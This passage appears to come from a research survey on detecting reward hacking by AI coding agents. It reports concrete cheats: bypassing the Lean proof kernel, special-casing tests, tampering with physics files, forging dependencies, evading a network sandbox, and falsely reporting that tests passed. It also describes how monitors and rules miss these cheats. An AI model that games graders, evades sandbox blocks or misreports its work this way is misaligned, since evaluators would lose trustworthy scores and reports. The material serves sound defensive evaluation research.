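*HPCAgent-Bench* applies a more generous limit automatically. It treats a result as suspect if the reported time implies moving data at more than twice the hardware's peak speed, or if the speedup exceeds 2,000 times on the main processor or 16,000 times on the GPU. It excludes inputs with suspect results from the score, and if all of them are suspect, it credits the submission with no speedup. This removes most of the reward for an absurd reading without accusing anyone of cheating. But a submission can greatly inflate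 its speedup and still stay under 16,000 times, so the check relies mainly on the data-movement limit.

A bound check is easy to add and worth having even in a benchmark with good function checks. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) reports that the grader accepted physically impossible scores in open GPU competitions, where participants could read the evaluation code.

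### Timing from inside or outside the process

*CANN Bench* takes timings from a profiler, a tool that records what the processor executes, and gives credit for speed only if it can attribute the work to the submitted kernel. This is stricter than checking that nobody replaced the timing function, because a submission that leaves the function intact still gets no credit for speed if the profiler has no record of its kernel running.

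The profiler is still software on the same machine, so *CANN Bench* has to protect it from the submission too. Its July 2026 release describes the defences only in general terms, to avoid revealing what triggers them. It gives no counts of attempted or detected hacks, so readers can't compare its detection rate with that of *SOL-ExecBench*.

*RealisticTritonBench*, published in August 2026, measures time from outside the process that runs the agent's kernel. It puts the kernel into a complete AI framework running a language model, and a separate client program sends requests to the model. The client measures how long the first piece of text takes to arrive and the average time for each later piece. If the response depends on work in another stream, thread or process, the client has to wait for that work.

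A separate timer is a better defence against replaced clocks than an address check because it doesn't need a list of functions or a well-timed comparison. It also lets legitimate kernels use multiple streams. However, *RealisticTritonBench* bases its claim on the design and doesn't report any attacks on it. The argument also assumes that an accuracy test will catch wrong outputs. If the accuracy and speed tests are separate runs, code that behaves differently in each could still get a better score.

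Timing from outside the process gives a weaker signal. If a kernel accounts for 5% of a request's time, making it 20% faster shortens the whole request by only about 0.8%, which is less than the run-to-run variation of roughly 1% in *RealisticTritonBench*. Doubling the kernel's speed saves only 2.5%. An in-process timer would measure either improvement easily.

The benchmark allows for this difficulty by counting a solution as successful if it passes the tests, keeps the model accurate and achieves at least 0.98 times the reference speed on both measures. In the 5% example, the kernel could take about 40% longer than the reference and still meet the speed requirement. Across five models, the average speedups were 1.06 for the first piece of text and 0.96 for later ones, though one unusually high result based on few cases raised the first figure. The test is therefore good at checking that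 a kernel is usable in practice, but it can't rank kernels by small differences in speed.

An evaluator could time a single kernel from outside the submission's process by requesting many runs at once. With 1,000 runs of 90 microseconds each, a fixed communication delay of 100 microseconds would add only about 0.1% to the total. But the submission's process would control the runs and might skip some, so the trusted process would have to supply different inputs and check the outputs, which takes more work than reading a clock.

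For most benchmarks, the practical choice is to rank kernels with an in-process timer and retest only the fastest ones with a timer outside the process, because the external test is slower. The in-process rules then need to block common tricks with little overhead. Large gains should still appear in the retest, but small ones may be lost in measurement noise, and an evaluator shouldn't treat that as evidence of tampering.

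### How patched graders held up

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when attackers keep trying, which none of the benchmarks above shows. They had one language model attack a grader and another patch it. Although models wrote the patches, the finished grader is ordinary code. It includes many of the rules described above, such as saving the original functions before loading a submission, rejecting tensor subclasses and synchronising streams.

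The loop used Gemini 3 Flash on 100 KernelBench tasks that share a grader. Zhong, Segal and colleagues then evaluated the result on one task, matrix multiplication, with two stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 133 attacks based on published exploits, and each model made 49 attacks without hints. Together, the models also submitted 99 honest attempts.

| Share that the grader accepted | Original grader | Patched grader, as the loop left it | Patched grader after relaxing two rules |
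|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's attacks with hints | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini's attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7's attacks without hints | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini's honest attempts | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7's honest attempts | 90% | 0% | 92% |

The patched grader in the middle column stopped every attack but also every honest attempt, so a low attack rate is weak evidence on its own that a patch works. The patches had broken PyTorch's standard method for loading custom GPU code. To save time, the loop had tested each patch against a single reference solution, which still passed because it didn't use that method.

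Of the two rules that had to be relaxed, one blocked code from inspecting the functions above it in the call stack, which also disabled the loading method. The other ran each trial in a separate subprocess or thread, which broke some solutions that called a GPU library directly. Isolation can therefore reject legitimate code as well as protect the grader, and an evaluator needs a varied set of legitimate solutions to check whether it does.

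After the relaxation, the results are encouraging but limited, because an attack counted as successful only if the grader reported a speedup of at least 12 times. A false speedup of three times would have counted as a failure, although it could easily change a leaderboard. The 0% therefore applies to large false speedups, like the false 10 in the earlier example, and doesn't rule out moderate ones, like the false 55.

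The attackers also had no chance to adapt, because Zhong, Segal and colleagues collected the attacks once and ran the same submissions against every version of the grader. With no successes in 49 attempts, similar new attacks could still succeed up to about 6% of the time. An agent that could study the patched rules would probably do better. The attacking model inside the loop could read the grader's code, and it was still finding new exploits when the experiment stopped after 14 rounds.

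Not every round made the grader safer. After five rounds, the strict version blocked all of Gemini's no-hint attacks, but relaxing the same two rules let 61% of them through. By the eighth round, other patches had closed the gap, so relaxing the rules no longer helped attacks succeed. An evaluator who loosens a rule to accept honest work should rerun the old attacks before using the grader again.

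## Audits of recorded agent runs using infrastructure evidence

The checks in the GPU-kernel benchmarks run alongside the grader and are designed for one kind of task. An auditor must decide from the record of a finished run, on any benchmark, whether the agent earned its score. The most thorough attempt at this so far is BenchShield (Zheng et al., September 2026), which applies fixed rules to records kept by the host machine and uses language models for questions the rules can't settle.

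### Two cheats that an isolated grader accepted

Isolating the grader isn't enough to prevent cheating. In two runs on Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent cheated and scored 1.00 even though the grader ran in its own environment.

One task asked for a proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof. The agent switched on a debugging option that skips the kernel's check and then submitted a proof that the kernel would have rejected. The grader applied the agent's patch, rebuilt the project from scratch and found no error. The agent could do this without modifying the grader because the source file it was supposed to submit could also contain a setting that controlled how the grader checked the proof.

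The other task, described in section 3, was to group telecom records. The agent copied the hidden labels from the task's public repository. The submitted file was correct, so a grader that checked only the file could not detect the copying.

Banning the debugging option and blocking the repository would not help with the next task, so Zheng and colleagues tried to list every condition that must hold between setup and scoring.

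### Seven conditions for a valid score

BenchShield follows a run through the six phases described in section 1, from setup to the release of logs. It requires six structural conditions, I1 to I6, and one semantic condition, I7. The examples in the last column apply these conditions to the small repository with merge().

| Condition | What must hold | How a run on merge() could break it |
|---|---|---|
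| I1 Observation | Protected information stays hidden from the agent | The agent opens a file of hidden tests |
| I2 Authority | The agent doesn't control anything that belongs to the grader | The agent edits test_solution.py |
| I3 Handoff | Only declared files pass from the agent to the grader | A planted conftest.py reaches the grader |
| I4 Reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted grader's output | The runner reads a results file that the agent wrote |
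| I5 Failure handling | A crash, timeout or skipped test never counts as a pass | The process exits early with code 0, and the grader accepts it |
| I6 Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers don't reveal secrets or affect later runs | A published log shows the next agent the expected values |
| I7 Semantic adequacy | An accepted result means that the agent did the task | merge() returns a hard-coded answer |

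A single cheat can break several conditions in sequence. The Lean proof broke I2, because the agent controlled a setting that should have belonged to the grader, and I3, because that setting was included in the declared patch. It also left a gap under I7, because the project built correctly without containing a valid proof.

To check the structural conditions, BenchShield reduces the run to six types of event:

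```
Expose(r, a)    resource r becomes visible to actor a
Mutate(r, a)    actor a changes or controls resource r
Handoff(h)      declared object h passes to the grader
Verify(I, v)    grading procedure v runs on inputs I
Reward(s, x)    the runner reads score x from source s
Release(r, a)   resource r goes out to actor a
```

An event such as `Mutate(test_solution.py, agent)` puts the run in a "bad state" and breaks I2. A seventh type, the semantic witness, records an auditor's judgement about a piece of evidence, for example that a downloaded file contains the answers. It can't change the structural events.

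Zheng and colleagues wrote the phases and conditions in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to another. They ran TLC, a program that explores every state a finite TLA+ model can reach. TLC confirmed that safe configurations never reach a bad state and that at least one honest run can finish. It also found a violating run for each protection they switched off. They checked that an honest run could finish because a model in which no run can finish would also never reach a bad state. The over-patched KernelBench grader in section 5 had this fault.

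Model checking can miss flaws in the real environment because it verifies only the model. If the model treats test_solution.py as read-only but the real container lets the agent write to it, TLC won't detect the discrepancy. The model also treats a submitted file as a single object, so it can't represent a setting hidden inside an otherwise permitted file, like the one in the Lean proof. The structural check doesn't cover I7, which the model records as a question for someone to review.

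### From records to verdicts

Each task needs a "binding", a configuration that assigns its files and network resources to roles. For merge(), the binding would list solution.py as the declared handoff and give test_solution.py to the grader. BenchShield generates most of it from the task's own files. The main algorithm then works through the run's records in order:

1. Fix a copy of the record so that nobody can change it later.
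2. Classify the record as a structural event, a supporting observation or unknown.
3. If it is unknown and could affect the reward, stop and return "inconclusive".
4. If it is a structural event, update the state of the run and check it against I1 to I6.
5. If it needs interpretation, send the relevant evidence to a language-model auditor.
6. After the last record, combine the structural result with the auditors' valid labels into a verdict.

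An audit returns one of the four verdicts described in section 1. Suppose the agent can write to test_solution.py. If it leaves the file alone, the verdict is VectorExposed. If it edits the file, the verdict is AgentViolation, even if the grader restores the original before scoring, because attempts count as violations. If the evaluator had protected the file and the records were complete, an honest run would get Checked. A gap in the records leads to a verdict of Inconclusive.

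The published algorithm contradicts these definitions in one place, where it returns Inconclusive as soon as a run reaches a bad state. This is probably a mistake in the printed version, because elsewhere Zheng and colleagues count structural violations as evidence against the agent. An implementation based on the algorithm alone would lose many of the method's most useful verdicts.

### The corpus and the figure of 69%

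To test BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues built a labelled collection of runs from three benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed each run independently and then resolved their disagreements.

| Benchmark | Public runs | Runs in the corpus | With reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Not given | 383 | 252 (66%) |
| SkillsBench | 23,648 | 55 | 48 (87%) |
| ClawsBench | 7,834 | 18 | 14 (78%) |
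| **Total** | **Over 31,000** | **456** | **314 (69%)** |

The 69% doesn't estimate how often agents cheat, because the corpus is a selection and includes exploits that somebody deliberately elicited. Zheng and colleagues nonetheless present the figure as confirming the scale of the problem. On SkillsBench, the 48 cases are 87% of the runs in the corpus but only 0.2% of the public runs they came from. The true rate could be anywhere above 0.2%, because nobody adjudicated the other 23,593 runs.

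For 43% of the cheating episodes, the annotators couldn't assign the opportunity to any defined type. About half of their notes on these episodes describe agents relying on a weakness that the grader didn't have, so those attempts could never have worked. METR counted similar mistaken attempts by o3 as reward hacking. About another fifth of the notes describe a grader that loads the submission with a function like Python's pickle.load, which can run code hidden in a data file. This weakness is real, and a simple search of the grader's source code would find it.

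The corpus is more informative about how cheating unfolds. The 314 runs contain 419 episodes. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. Cheating usually followed some legitimate work, so checking only the initial workspace would miss most of it. Most episodes that led from one weakness to another also moved from one condition to another. The most common transition, with 24 cases, was from controlling something that belonged to the grader to supplying the score from an untrusted source. Another 21 cases went from the same starting point to a failure that counted as a pass. Catching either step is enough to flag such a run, but not to reconstruct what happened.

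### Finding the routes before a run

BenchShield can also examine a task before any agent attempts it. It labels everything the agent could control, any protected information, possible failures and leftovers from earlier runs, then traces where each could flow. The task is exposed if something the agent controls could reach the score without passing through a declared handoff.

Zheng and colleagues compared this analysis with BenchJack, the benchmark scanner from *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. BenchJack directs a coding agent to look for eight classes of flaw, aided by fixed rules that search for patterns such as risky function calls. Both systems used Claude Opus 5 and ran five times each on the same task files. The table shows the share of known exploit chains in which each system found every step.

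| Benchmark | BenchShield, average of one audit | BenchShield, five audits combined | BenchJack, average of one audit | BenchJack, five audits combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 73% | 88% | 25% | 25% |
| ClawsBench | 95% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 66% | 77% | 19% | 23% |

BenchShield's headline range of 77–100%, against BenchJack's 23–94%, is for five audits combined. The range for a single BenchShield audit is 66–95%. On Terminal-Bench 3, one BenchShield audit cost $2.05 per task and one BenchJack audit $5.91, so the five audits behind BenchShield's 77% would cost about $10 per task. The ClawsBench results provide little evidence about either system because the benchmark's 12 tasks are variants of one environment.

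BenchShield's advantage on the other two benchmarks is large, but the comparison favours it in some ways. Zheng and colleagues scored both systems on seven conditions they had defined themselves. They translated BenchJack's findings into these conditions using a blind procedure fixed in advance, and most of the findings were too general to count. They also switched off the stage in which BenchJack builds a working exploit, which is how it normally confirms a flaw. The scores measure only recall, so a scanner that reported every imaginable route would do very well, and BenchShield does report more types of problem per task than BenchJack.

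This result also depends partly on language models. Tracing the flows is deterministic, but the models supply some of the facts, such as whether a setup file contains an answer.

### Deciding whether an agent used a route

The runtime test checked whether BenchShield could distinguish a run that used an exposed route from one that didn't. Zheng and colleagues chose 60 tasks where the static analysis couldn't determine this and planned three runs of each. Of these 180 runs, 36 couldn't be set up, which left 144.

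| Type of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no exposed route (34) | **34** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, exposed route (50) | 0 | **37** | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit (60) | 0 | 2 | **50** | 8 |

Bold marks the correct verdicts. Of the 126 runs that got a verdict, 121 got the correct one, which gives the reported accuracy of 96%. Accuracy drops to 84% if the 18 inconclusive runs count as failures. Recall on the exploits was 83% (50 of 60), and BenchShield wrongly flagged the agent in 3 of 84 honest runs (3.6%). Zheng and colleagues stress that no exploit received the Checked verdict, but two exploits got VectorExposed, the correct verdict for an honest run on a flawed task.

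The runs were also more predictable than new ones would be. Runs in the first row executed each task's reference solution, agents in the second row had guidance towards an honest solution, and the exploits replayed tool calls from the corpus. None of the agents knew BenchShield's rules or had a reason to evade them.

### What the rules contributed

The 96% accuracy figure is for the whole system, including six language-model auditors, and there is no separate figure for the rules. The rules' clearest advantages are cost and repeatability. The structural verdict needs no model, whereas a verdict that includes the auditors costs $5 to $10, so auditing all 31,000 public runs with the auditors would cost at least $155,000. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors also make the final verdict less repeatable.

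Two cases show what the rules missed. In one, the agent had to write a grader for maths answers and test it on a small language model's output. Its grader memorised the practice examples and then searched the call stack for the expected verdict, much as o3's kernel had searched for the correct answer. The agent also filled in the results file from the answer key without running the model. The recorded actions were all permitted writes to the workspace, and the stack search happened later, when the official grader loaded the submitted code.

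In the other case, the agent had to calculate how a two-legged robot should walk, jump and run. Its program rewrote the robot's description file so that the parts had almost no mass, which let nearly any movement pass the physics check. The program ran during grading, so even a complete log would have recorded the change as the grader's.

An auditor that read the submitted files caught the tampering in both runs. In the robot case, it also had the edit history, which showed that the agent had fixed a bug that would have stopped the tampering from working. Without the auditor, BenchShield would have returned Inconclusive for both runs.

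It seems a fixed rule could have caught the robot case, though. Comparing hashes of the description file from before and after the submitted program ran would have revealed the change, and running the program under its own user account would have shown which account made it. The false results file is harder to catch, because a rule would need evidence that the model had run.

Static analysis has a different limitation, as a third case shows. The agent found that the service managing its container accepted commands from inside the container without a password, and used the service to place its answer in an output directory that it had no permission to write to. No scan of the task could have found this route, because the service appears in none of the task's files. Every benchmark on that platform with the same configuration has the same weakness. The answer failed a validity check and scored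 zero, but the annotators still counted the attempt. The task also looks faulty, since an honest agent with the same permissions would apparently have had nowhere to put its answer.

### The transcript-only figure of 36%

Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, transcript and score, but no host records, and asked whether the agent had cheated. The model was right 36% of the time, and they concluded that a transcript alone doesn't contain enough information to tell.

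That conclusion doesn't follow from the figure. A detector with no useful information would be right about half the time on a balanced sample. This one flagged 35% of the cheating runs and 62.5% of the honest ones. The error rates imply a sample of 40 runs of each kind, and random guessing would do this badly on that many runs only about 1% of the time. The model was therefore responding to something in the transcripts, but in the wrong direction. Its criteria for cheating may have differed from the annotators', or the honest runs may have looked unusually suspicious.

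The 96% and 36% figures also come from different samples. BenchShield had six specialised auditors and could decline to answer, while the transcript-only model made a single yes-or-no judgement. The gap reflects both better evidence and a better procedure, so it can't show how much the host records added, and 36% isn't a fair estimate of what a well-designed transcript monitor can do.

### What isolation removes

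Zheng and colleagues also used the corpus to estimate which cheats common security measures would have prevented. They considered six measures, one at a time, for the 178 task versions with at least one known exploit. They credited a measure for a task only if it would have blocked every known route through the condition in question.

| Measure, used alone | Exposures it would have removed |
|---|---|
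| Separate environment for the grader | 82–95% for each of I1 to I4, and some of I6 |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of I1 |
| Running the agent as an ordinary user | About half of I1 and I2 |
| Read-only task files | A third of I2 |
| Restricting system calls and privileges | About 2% |
| Blocking the network | About 2% |

None of the six affected I5 or I7, because the six control what the agent can reach, while I5 and I7 depend on how the grader interprets what it receives. An early exit, for example, works just as well in a separate environment. I5 can be fixed with an ordinary rule inside the grader, like the one in section 1 that requires evidence that the tests finished. I7 has no similar general fix, because a rule would have to define what counts as doing the task.

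These percentages come from tracing recorded episodes. Nobody reran the agents with the measures in place, and an agent that finds one route blocked may look for another. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* when they cut off network access on a revised benchmark of real software tasks. Some agents that could no longer download a dependency forged one by editing the local store of downloaded packages or serving an invented version from the same machine.

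Such a forgery doesn't show up in a diff of the submitted code, but it changes the result if the grader runs in the agent's container. The original benchmark ran its grader there, and a scripted agent got full marks by replacing the python3 program with one that prints "PASSED". Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the container and grade it there. Every forged dependency they describe had passed in the agent's container but failed in the clean one.

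A clean container can't catch a forgery inside the patch, as the Lean proof shows. To find such forgeries, Dan and colleagues search patches for suspicious patterns, such as a dependency redirected to a folder within the patch or a large new directory that imitates an outside library.

### Copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro

The 2% figure for blocking the network comes from a corpus in which most exploits were local, but the answers to benchmarks made from old public bugs are online. In June 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, audited runs for retrieved answers on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 public tasks from real repositories. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions.

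The 63% comes from a language-model auditor that read the transcripts without knowing which runs had passed. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor. It found that the agent had looked up the merged fix online in 57% of all runs and searched the repository's history in 9%. Cursor, which ran the study, sells a rival model, Composer 2.5, and recommends evaluations built on private code like its own. However, Composer did worse than Opus in the next part of the study, so the results don't all favour the company.

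Cursor then ran the tasks in a stricter harness, which replaced each repository's history with a single commit and blocked network access except to a list of package registries.

| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | Not given | Under 1 |

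The restrictions could have lowered scores by obstructing honest work, since programmers also read documentation and old commits. The tiny drop for Opus 4.6 suggests that this effect was small, although newer models may also use the web more for legitimate purposes. The size of the drops also depends on the prompt. Jain notes that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to cheat. The repository images were also out of date, and SWE-bench's developers have since removed later commits from their images.

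The share of copied solutions overstates how much copying inflates a score. If Opus retrieved 63% of its successful solutions, those covered about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points. It could apparently solve around three quarters of those tasks without the fix. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same 731 tasks. A frontier model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of these (68%) when they blocked the site.

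The strict score is also an imperfect measure of ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, one task description called for a single space where the hidden test expected two. An agent that follows the description fails that task, while one that copies the published fix passes. Some of the 14 points may come from tasks like this, which no agent could solve reliably from the description.

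### Research or copying?

Logging network traffic and flagging visits to code-hosting sites may not be enough to replace the restrictions and the language-model auditor. In one of Jain's examples, the agent asked GitHub for the list of files changed by the merged fix, and the reply also contained the changes themselves. If the connection is encrypted, the log may show only that the agent contacted GitHub.

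A log with full addresses is more useful. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of retrieval that a rule could check for, including downloads of patch files, requests for a fix's changed files and searches for the exact title of an issue. Dan and colleagues found that 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code hosts when the network was open, and 25 of these downloaded the task's own repository. A rule that flagged only those 25 would be much easier to justify than one that flagged all 32. But an agent might download the repository to see how a function is used elsewhere, and the rule would miss an agent that got the fix from another site.

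Command logs have the same problem. Gui counts a routine listing of a repository's full history as honest work, even if it happens to show later commits, but counts searching later commits for the fix as cheating. Both can start with the same command. The agent's next actions usually distinguish them, but detecting the difference takes a reader or a much more elaborate rule. As explained in section 3, no rule can distinguish two runs that leave identical records.

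Comparing the submitted patch with the published fix would add evidence. If an agent had just downloaded the fix and then submitted a nearly identical patch, it probably copied the fix. For a one-line repair, though, an honest agent may well write the same line. A model may also remember the fix from its training, which Gui treats as honest and which no network restriction can prevent.

An evaluator who doesn't need to test web research can block web access, which is simpler than interpreting it, and use the log to find attempts to bypass the block. In one run that Dan and colleagues describe, Google's Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to its own model provider, the only destination allowed, and the sandbox refused it. The request shows that the agent tried to get around the block, regardless of what it would have done with the package.

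## Rules and language-model monitors compared on the same runs

BenchShield's 96% accuracy and the transcript-only model's 36% came from different samples, so comparing them doesn't show whether rules or monitors detect more cheating. A fair comparison requires running both on the same episodes, with labels that depend on neither. Such labels are hard to produce because a passing result doesn't show whether the agent cheated.

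### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Zhong and colleagues solved this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They had a language model alter the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the task description. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value. For example, a test for merge() might require [(1,6)] when the description implies [(1,5)]. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct assertion and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. The prompt tells agents to prioritize the description over the tests, so an agent that passes has broken its instructions.

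Some of the alterations didn't work. In SWE-bench, 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones still passed with the real fix or with no change at all, so Zhong and colleagues removed them. They couldn't run this check on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, because it has no standard solutions.

Ghosh used the LiveCodeBench tasks to compare rules with a language-model judge that monitored transcripts. Each agent worked in a container without network access, with one file for its function and another for the visible tests, and could submit up to three times. Three Anthropic models passed impossible tasks by cheating: Sonnet 5.5 on 39 of 180, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180, and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. Nine more cheats, eight by Sonnet and one by Haiku, came from runs in which the agent was told in the prompt that an AI reviewer would read the session.

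In all 55 cheats, the agent's final report admitted to using a special case, and a person confirmed this, so faulty alterations probably didn't distort the labels. No model passed a conflicting task, because a single special case can't return two answers to the same question. For comparison, Ghosh collected 202 honest passes on the original tasks.

### Why the judge caught twice as many cheats

Ghosh's rules read the signed log of tool calls, the changes to files and the kernel's network counters:

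| Rule | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| R1 | Changed test files |
| R2 | New files that affect testing |
| R4 | Reads outside the workspace |
| R5 | Tampering with the harness |
| R6 | Attempts to use the network |
| R7 | Values from the tests copied into the solution |

R3 is a hidden set of correct tests. Any run that passes an impossible task fails R3 by design, so Ghosh left it out of the comparison. The judge, Sonnet 5.5, read each run in three versions with different amounts of evidence.

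| Detector | Cheats caught | Honest passes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Judge, agent's final report only | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Judge, final report and list of changed files | 55 of 55 | 4 of 202 |
| All six rules | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| R7 alone, on cheats not used to design it | 20 of 44 | 0 of 202 |

The rules did badly because all 55 cheats involved special-casing. Five of the six rules check for tampering or forbidden access, so they had almost nothing to detect. In a pilot, before Ghosh added R7, the rules caught one of 11 cheats and the judge caught all 11.

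In merge(), an agent could evade R7 with a branch that adds one to the end point whenever there are exactly two ranges. The code would return the false answer [(1,6)] without containing (1,3), (2,5) or (1,6). Sonnet wrote similar code, such as a branch for all-zero inputs. Before the main runs, Ghosh set a target of 80% recall for R7, but R7 reached 45%.

The judge missed none of the 55 cheats, but a judge with a true recall of about 93% could do the same. Judging from the final report was easy because Ghosh had asked each agent to say what it had changed, and every agent that cheated reported it. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned the special case in none of their 52 cheats, so an evaluator who doesn't ask for a report shouldn't expect the same result. Sonnet was the judge and also wrote 47 of the cheats, and its own code may be unusually easy for it to read. Ghosh didn't try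 a judge from another company.

A set of 140 scripted cheats is better evidence of how the two methods compare across different tricks. The judge caught all 140 and the rules caught 119. Both methods caught all 60 cheats that edited the tests, replaced the test file or forced a successful exit. The 21 cheats that the rules missed all used special-casing, and 20 of them disguised the test values. Neither method flagged any of the 20 honest decoys. The rules' poor result on the natural cheats therefore reflects the kind of cheating that Ghosh's agents chose.

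That choice can change when an agent expects scrutiny. On the same 60 one-off tasks, the notice about an AI reviewer reduced Sonnet's cheats from 22 to eight. But the rules caught only one of the nine cheats that Sonnet and Haiku produced under the notice, compared with 26 of their 41 without it. The totals imply that the rules caught none of Opus's five. The nine cheats under the notice contained fewer values for R7 to match. Ghosh treats this comparison as exploratory and doesn't think those cheats were better hidden, since the judge caught them all. A developer who relied on the rules alone would have overestimated how well the notice worked.

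Ghosh wrote Tracekit and so had an interest in the signed record doing well. Ghosh had registered a prediction that rules on the record would catch cheats the judge missed, but reported that the evidence didn't support it.

### Events that only the record showed

In three runs, Sonnet made the kind of temporary edit described in section 3, changing the test file so that the impossible assertion would pass and restoring it after running the tests. R1 missed all three because it only compares the files before and after. One of the three runs was among the 55 cheats, so one cheating agent did edit a test during its run, although no cheating agent's final files contained an edited test. The record has an advantage here over the final files and the agent's report, but not over a judge given every tool call, which could also have seen the edits.

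In a later pilot, Ghosh ran Sonnet on 40 one-off tasks and scored the runs with the judge and a new set of rules. The judge caught the only special-case cheat, which the rules missed. The network counter caught the only network attempt (the two packets described in section 3), which the judge missed.

The other difference concerned false claims. In five of the 40 runs, the agent's first command wrote a solution and a report saying that the tests passed, before it had run any tests. The tests then failed, and all five agents corrected their reports before finishing. The judge flagged none of these runs, which is reasonable if the evaluator cares only about the final report. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent claims results before it has them would need the record.

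The rules should have caught all five runs but at first caught only one, mainly because of the exit-code mistake described in section 3. They also raised a false alarm about another run. A rule with a bug makes the same mistake every time, but Ghosh fixed the faults and rescored the same saved records without running the agents again. The rules then flagged all five runs with no false alarms.

A record of actions can also make an agent look more dishonest than it was. In an earlier pilot with a small Qwen model, labels based only on recorded actions marked nine runs as false claims of completion, but in all nine the agent had edited a contradictory test and disclosed the edit in its report.

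Both methods depend on evidence that the agent can't change. Ghosh's scripted demonstration used keyword programs in place of judges and covered six kinds of misconduct, including the rewritten transcript described in section 3. The program that read the agents' reports, logs and final changes missed four of the six. The program that read a transcript the agent could edit missed only the rewritten transcript. No language model took part, so the demonstration doesn't measure how easily a real judge is misled.

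### How many flags would be right?

Cheating was common in Ghosh's experiments because the tasks were impossible. Suppose instead that agents cheat in 1% of 10,000 runs, and that the error rates from the main comparison still apply:

| | Rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats flagged, out of 100 | 49 | 100 |
| Honest runs flagged, out of 9,900 | 245 | 245 |
| Share of flags that are cheats | 49/294 = 17% | 100/345 = 29% |

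Most flags would be wrong with either method, although the judge would catch every cheat. If 20% of runs were cheats, the share of flags that are correct would rise to 83% for the rules and 91% for the judge. An evaluator therefore can't apply these percentages to a benchmark with a different rate of cheating, even if the detector works equally well on both.

R7 flagged none of the 202 honest runs, so it looks much better on this measure, but 202 runs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of about 1.8%. At that rate, R7 would flag about 180 honest runs alongside 45 cheats, and only 20% of its flags would be correct. An evaluator who expects cheating to be rare needs thousands of honest runs to measure a false-positive rate this low.

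All five of the rules' flags on honest runs marked real attempts to use the network, which the kernel's counter confirmed. Two of the judge's five marked attempts to install a package. The other three came from a supposedly sound task whose visible test contradicted its description, and the agent wrote its code to fit the test. These three runs look much like the 55 cheats. They count as false positives only because Ghosh labelled every pass on an original task as honest.

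The 17% and 29% figures apply only if the evaluator is looking solely for undeserved passes. If the evaluator also forbids network access, the rules' five flags correctly detect a different violation. Reporting network attempts separately would let reviewers deal with them quickly and keep them out of the cheating count.

### Known exploits and an unfamiliar one

The rules did better than the monitors in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), an independent researcher's experiment using exploits that the rules already covered. The agent had to reconcile four customer orders with their delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders in its submitted list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by changing the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work.

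Honest failures can produce the same score as cheating. In each case below, the agent has handled two of the four required orders correctly, so its true progress is 50%:

| What the agent does about the rest | Visible score | Kind of run |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the other two orders from the list | 2/2 = 100% | Known exploit |
| Marks the other two complete without evidence | 4/4 = 100% | Known exploit |
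| Records wrong quantities for the other two and marks them complete | 4/4 = 100% | Honest failure |
| Adds two orders that nobody asked for and completes them | 4/6 = 67% | Exploit unknown to the rules |

A trusted reference score would be 50% in all four cases. The gap between the scores can't separate cheating from honest failure here, and it is smaller for the unfamiliar exploit than for the honest mistake. Kezendirane therefore labelled the runs by replaying every action. To check whether an exploit had raised the score, the program undid that exploit in the final state and recalculated the score.

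A Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced 60 runs, of which 14 contained a known exploit and 35 were honest failures. The monitors were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the same Llama model. One prompt listed the two known exploits as the only forms of manipulation. A broader prompt covered any action that raised the score without real progress. The table shows results for monitors that had the full log and a list of the changes each action made.

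| Detector | Known exploits caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini, broad prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini, narrow prompt | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Llama 8B, broad prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 8B, narrow prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |

The rules' perfect recall is less impressive because they implement the same two definitions that Kezendirane used to label the runs. The result confirms that a rule works well once someone has described the exploit exactly, but not that rules written before seeing any exploits would do as well. Kezendirane calls the rules a reference, not a competitor to the monitors.

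Gemini's result is imprecise because there were only 14 exploits. Its AUC for separating exploits from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.93. A combined check that flags a run when either Gemini or the rules flag it caught all 14 exploits and still raised only one false alarm, so both must have flagged the same honest failure.

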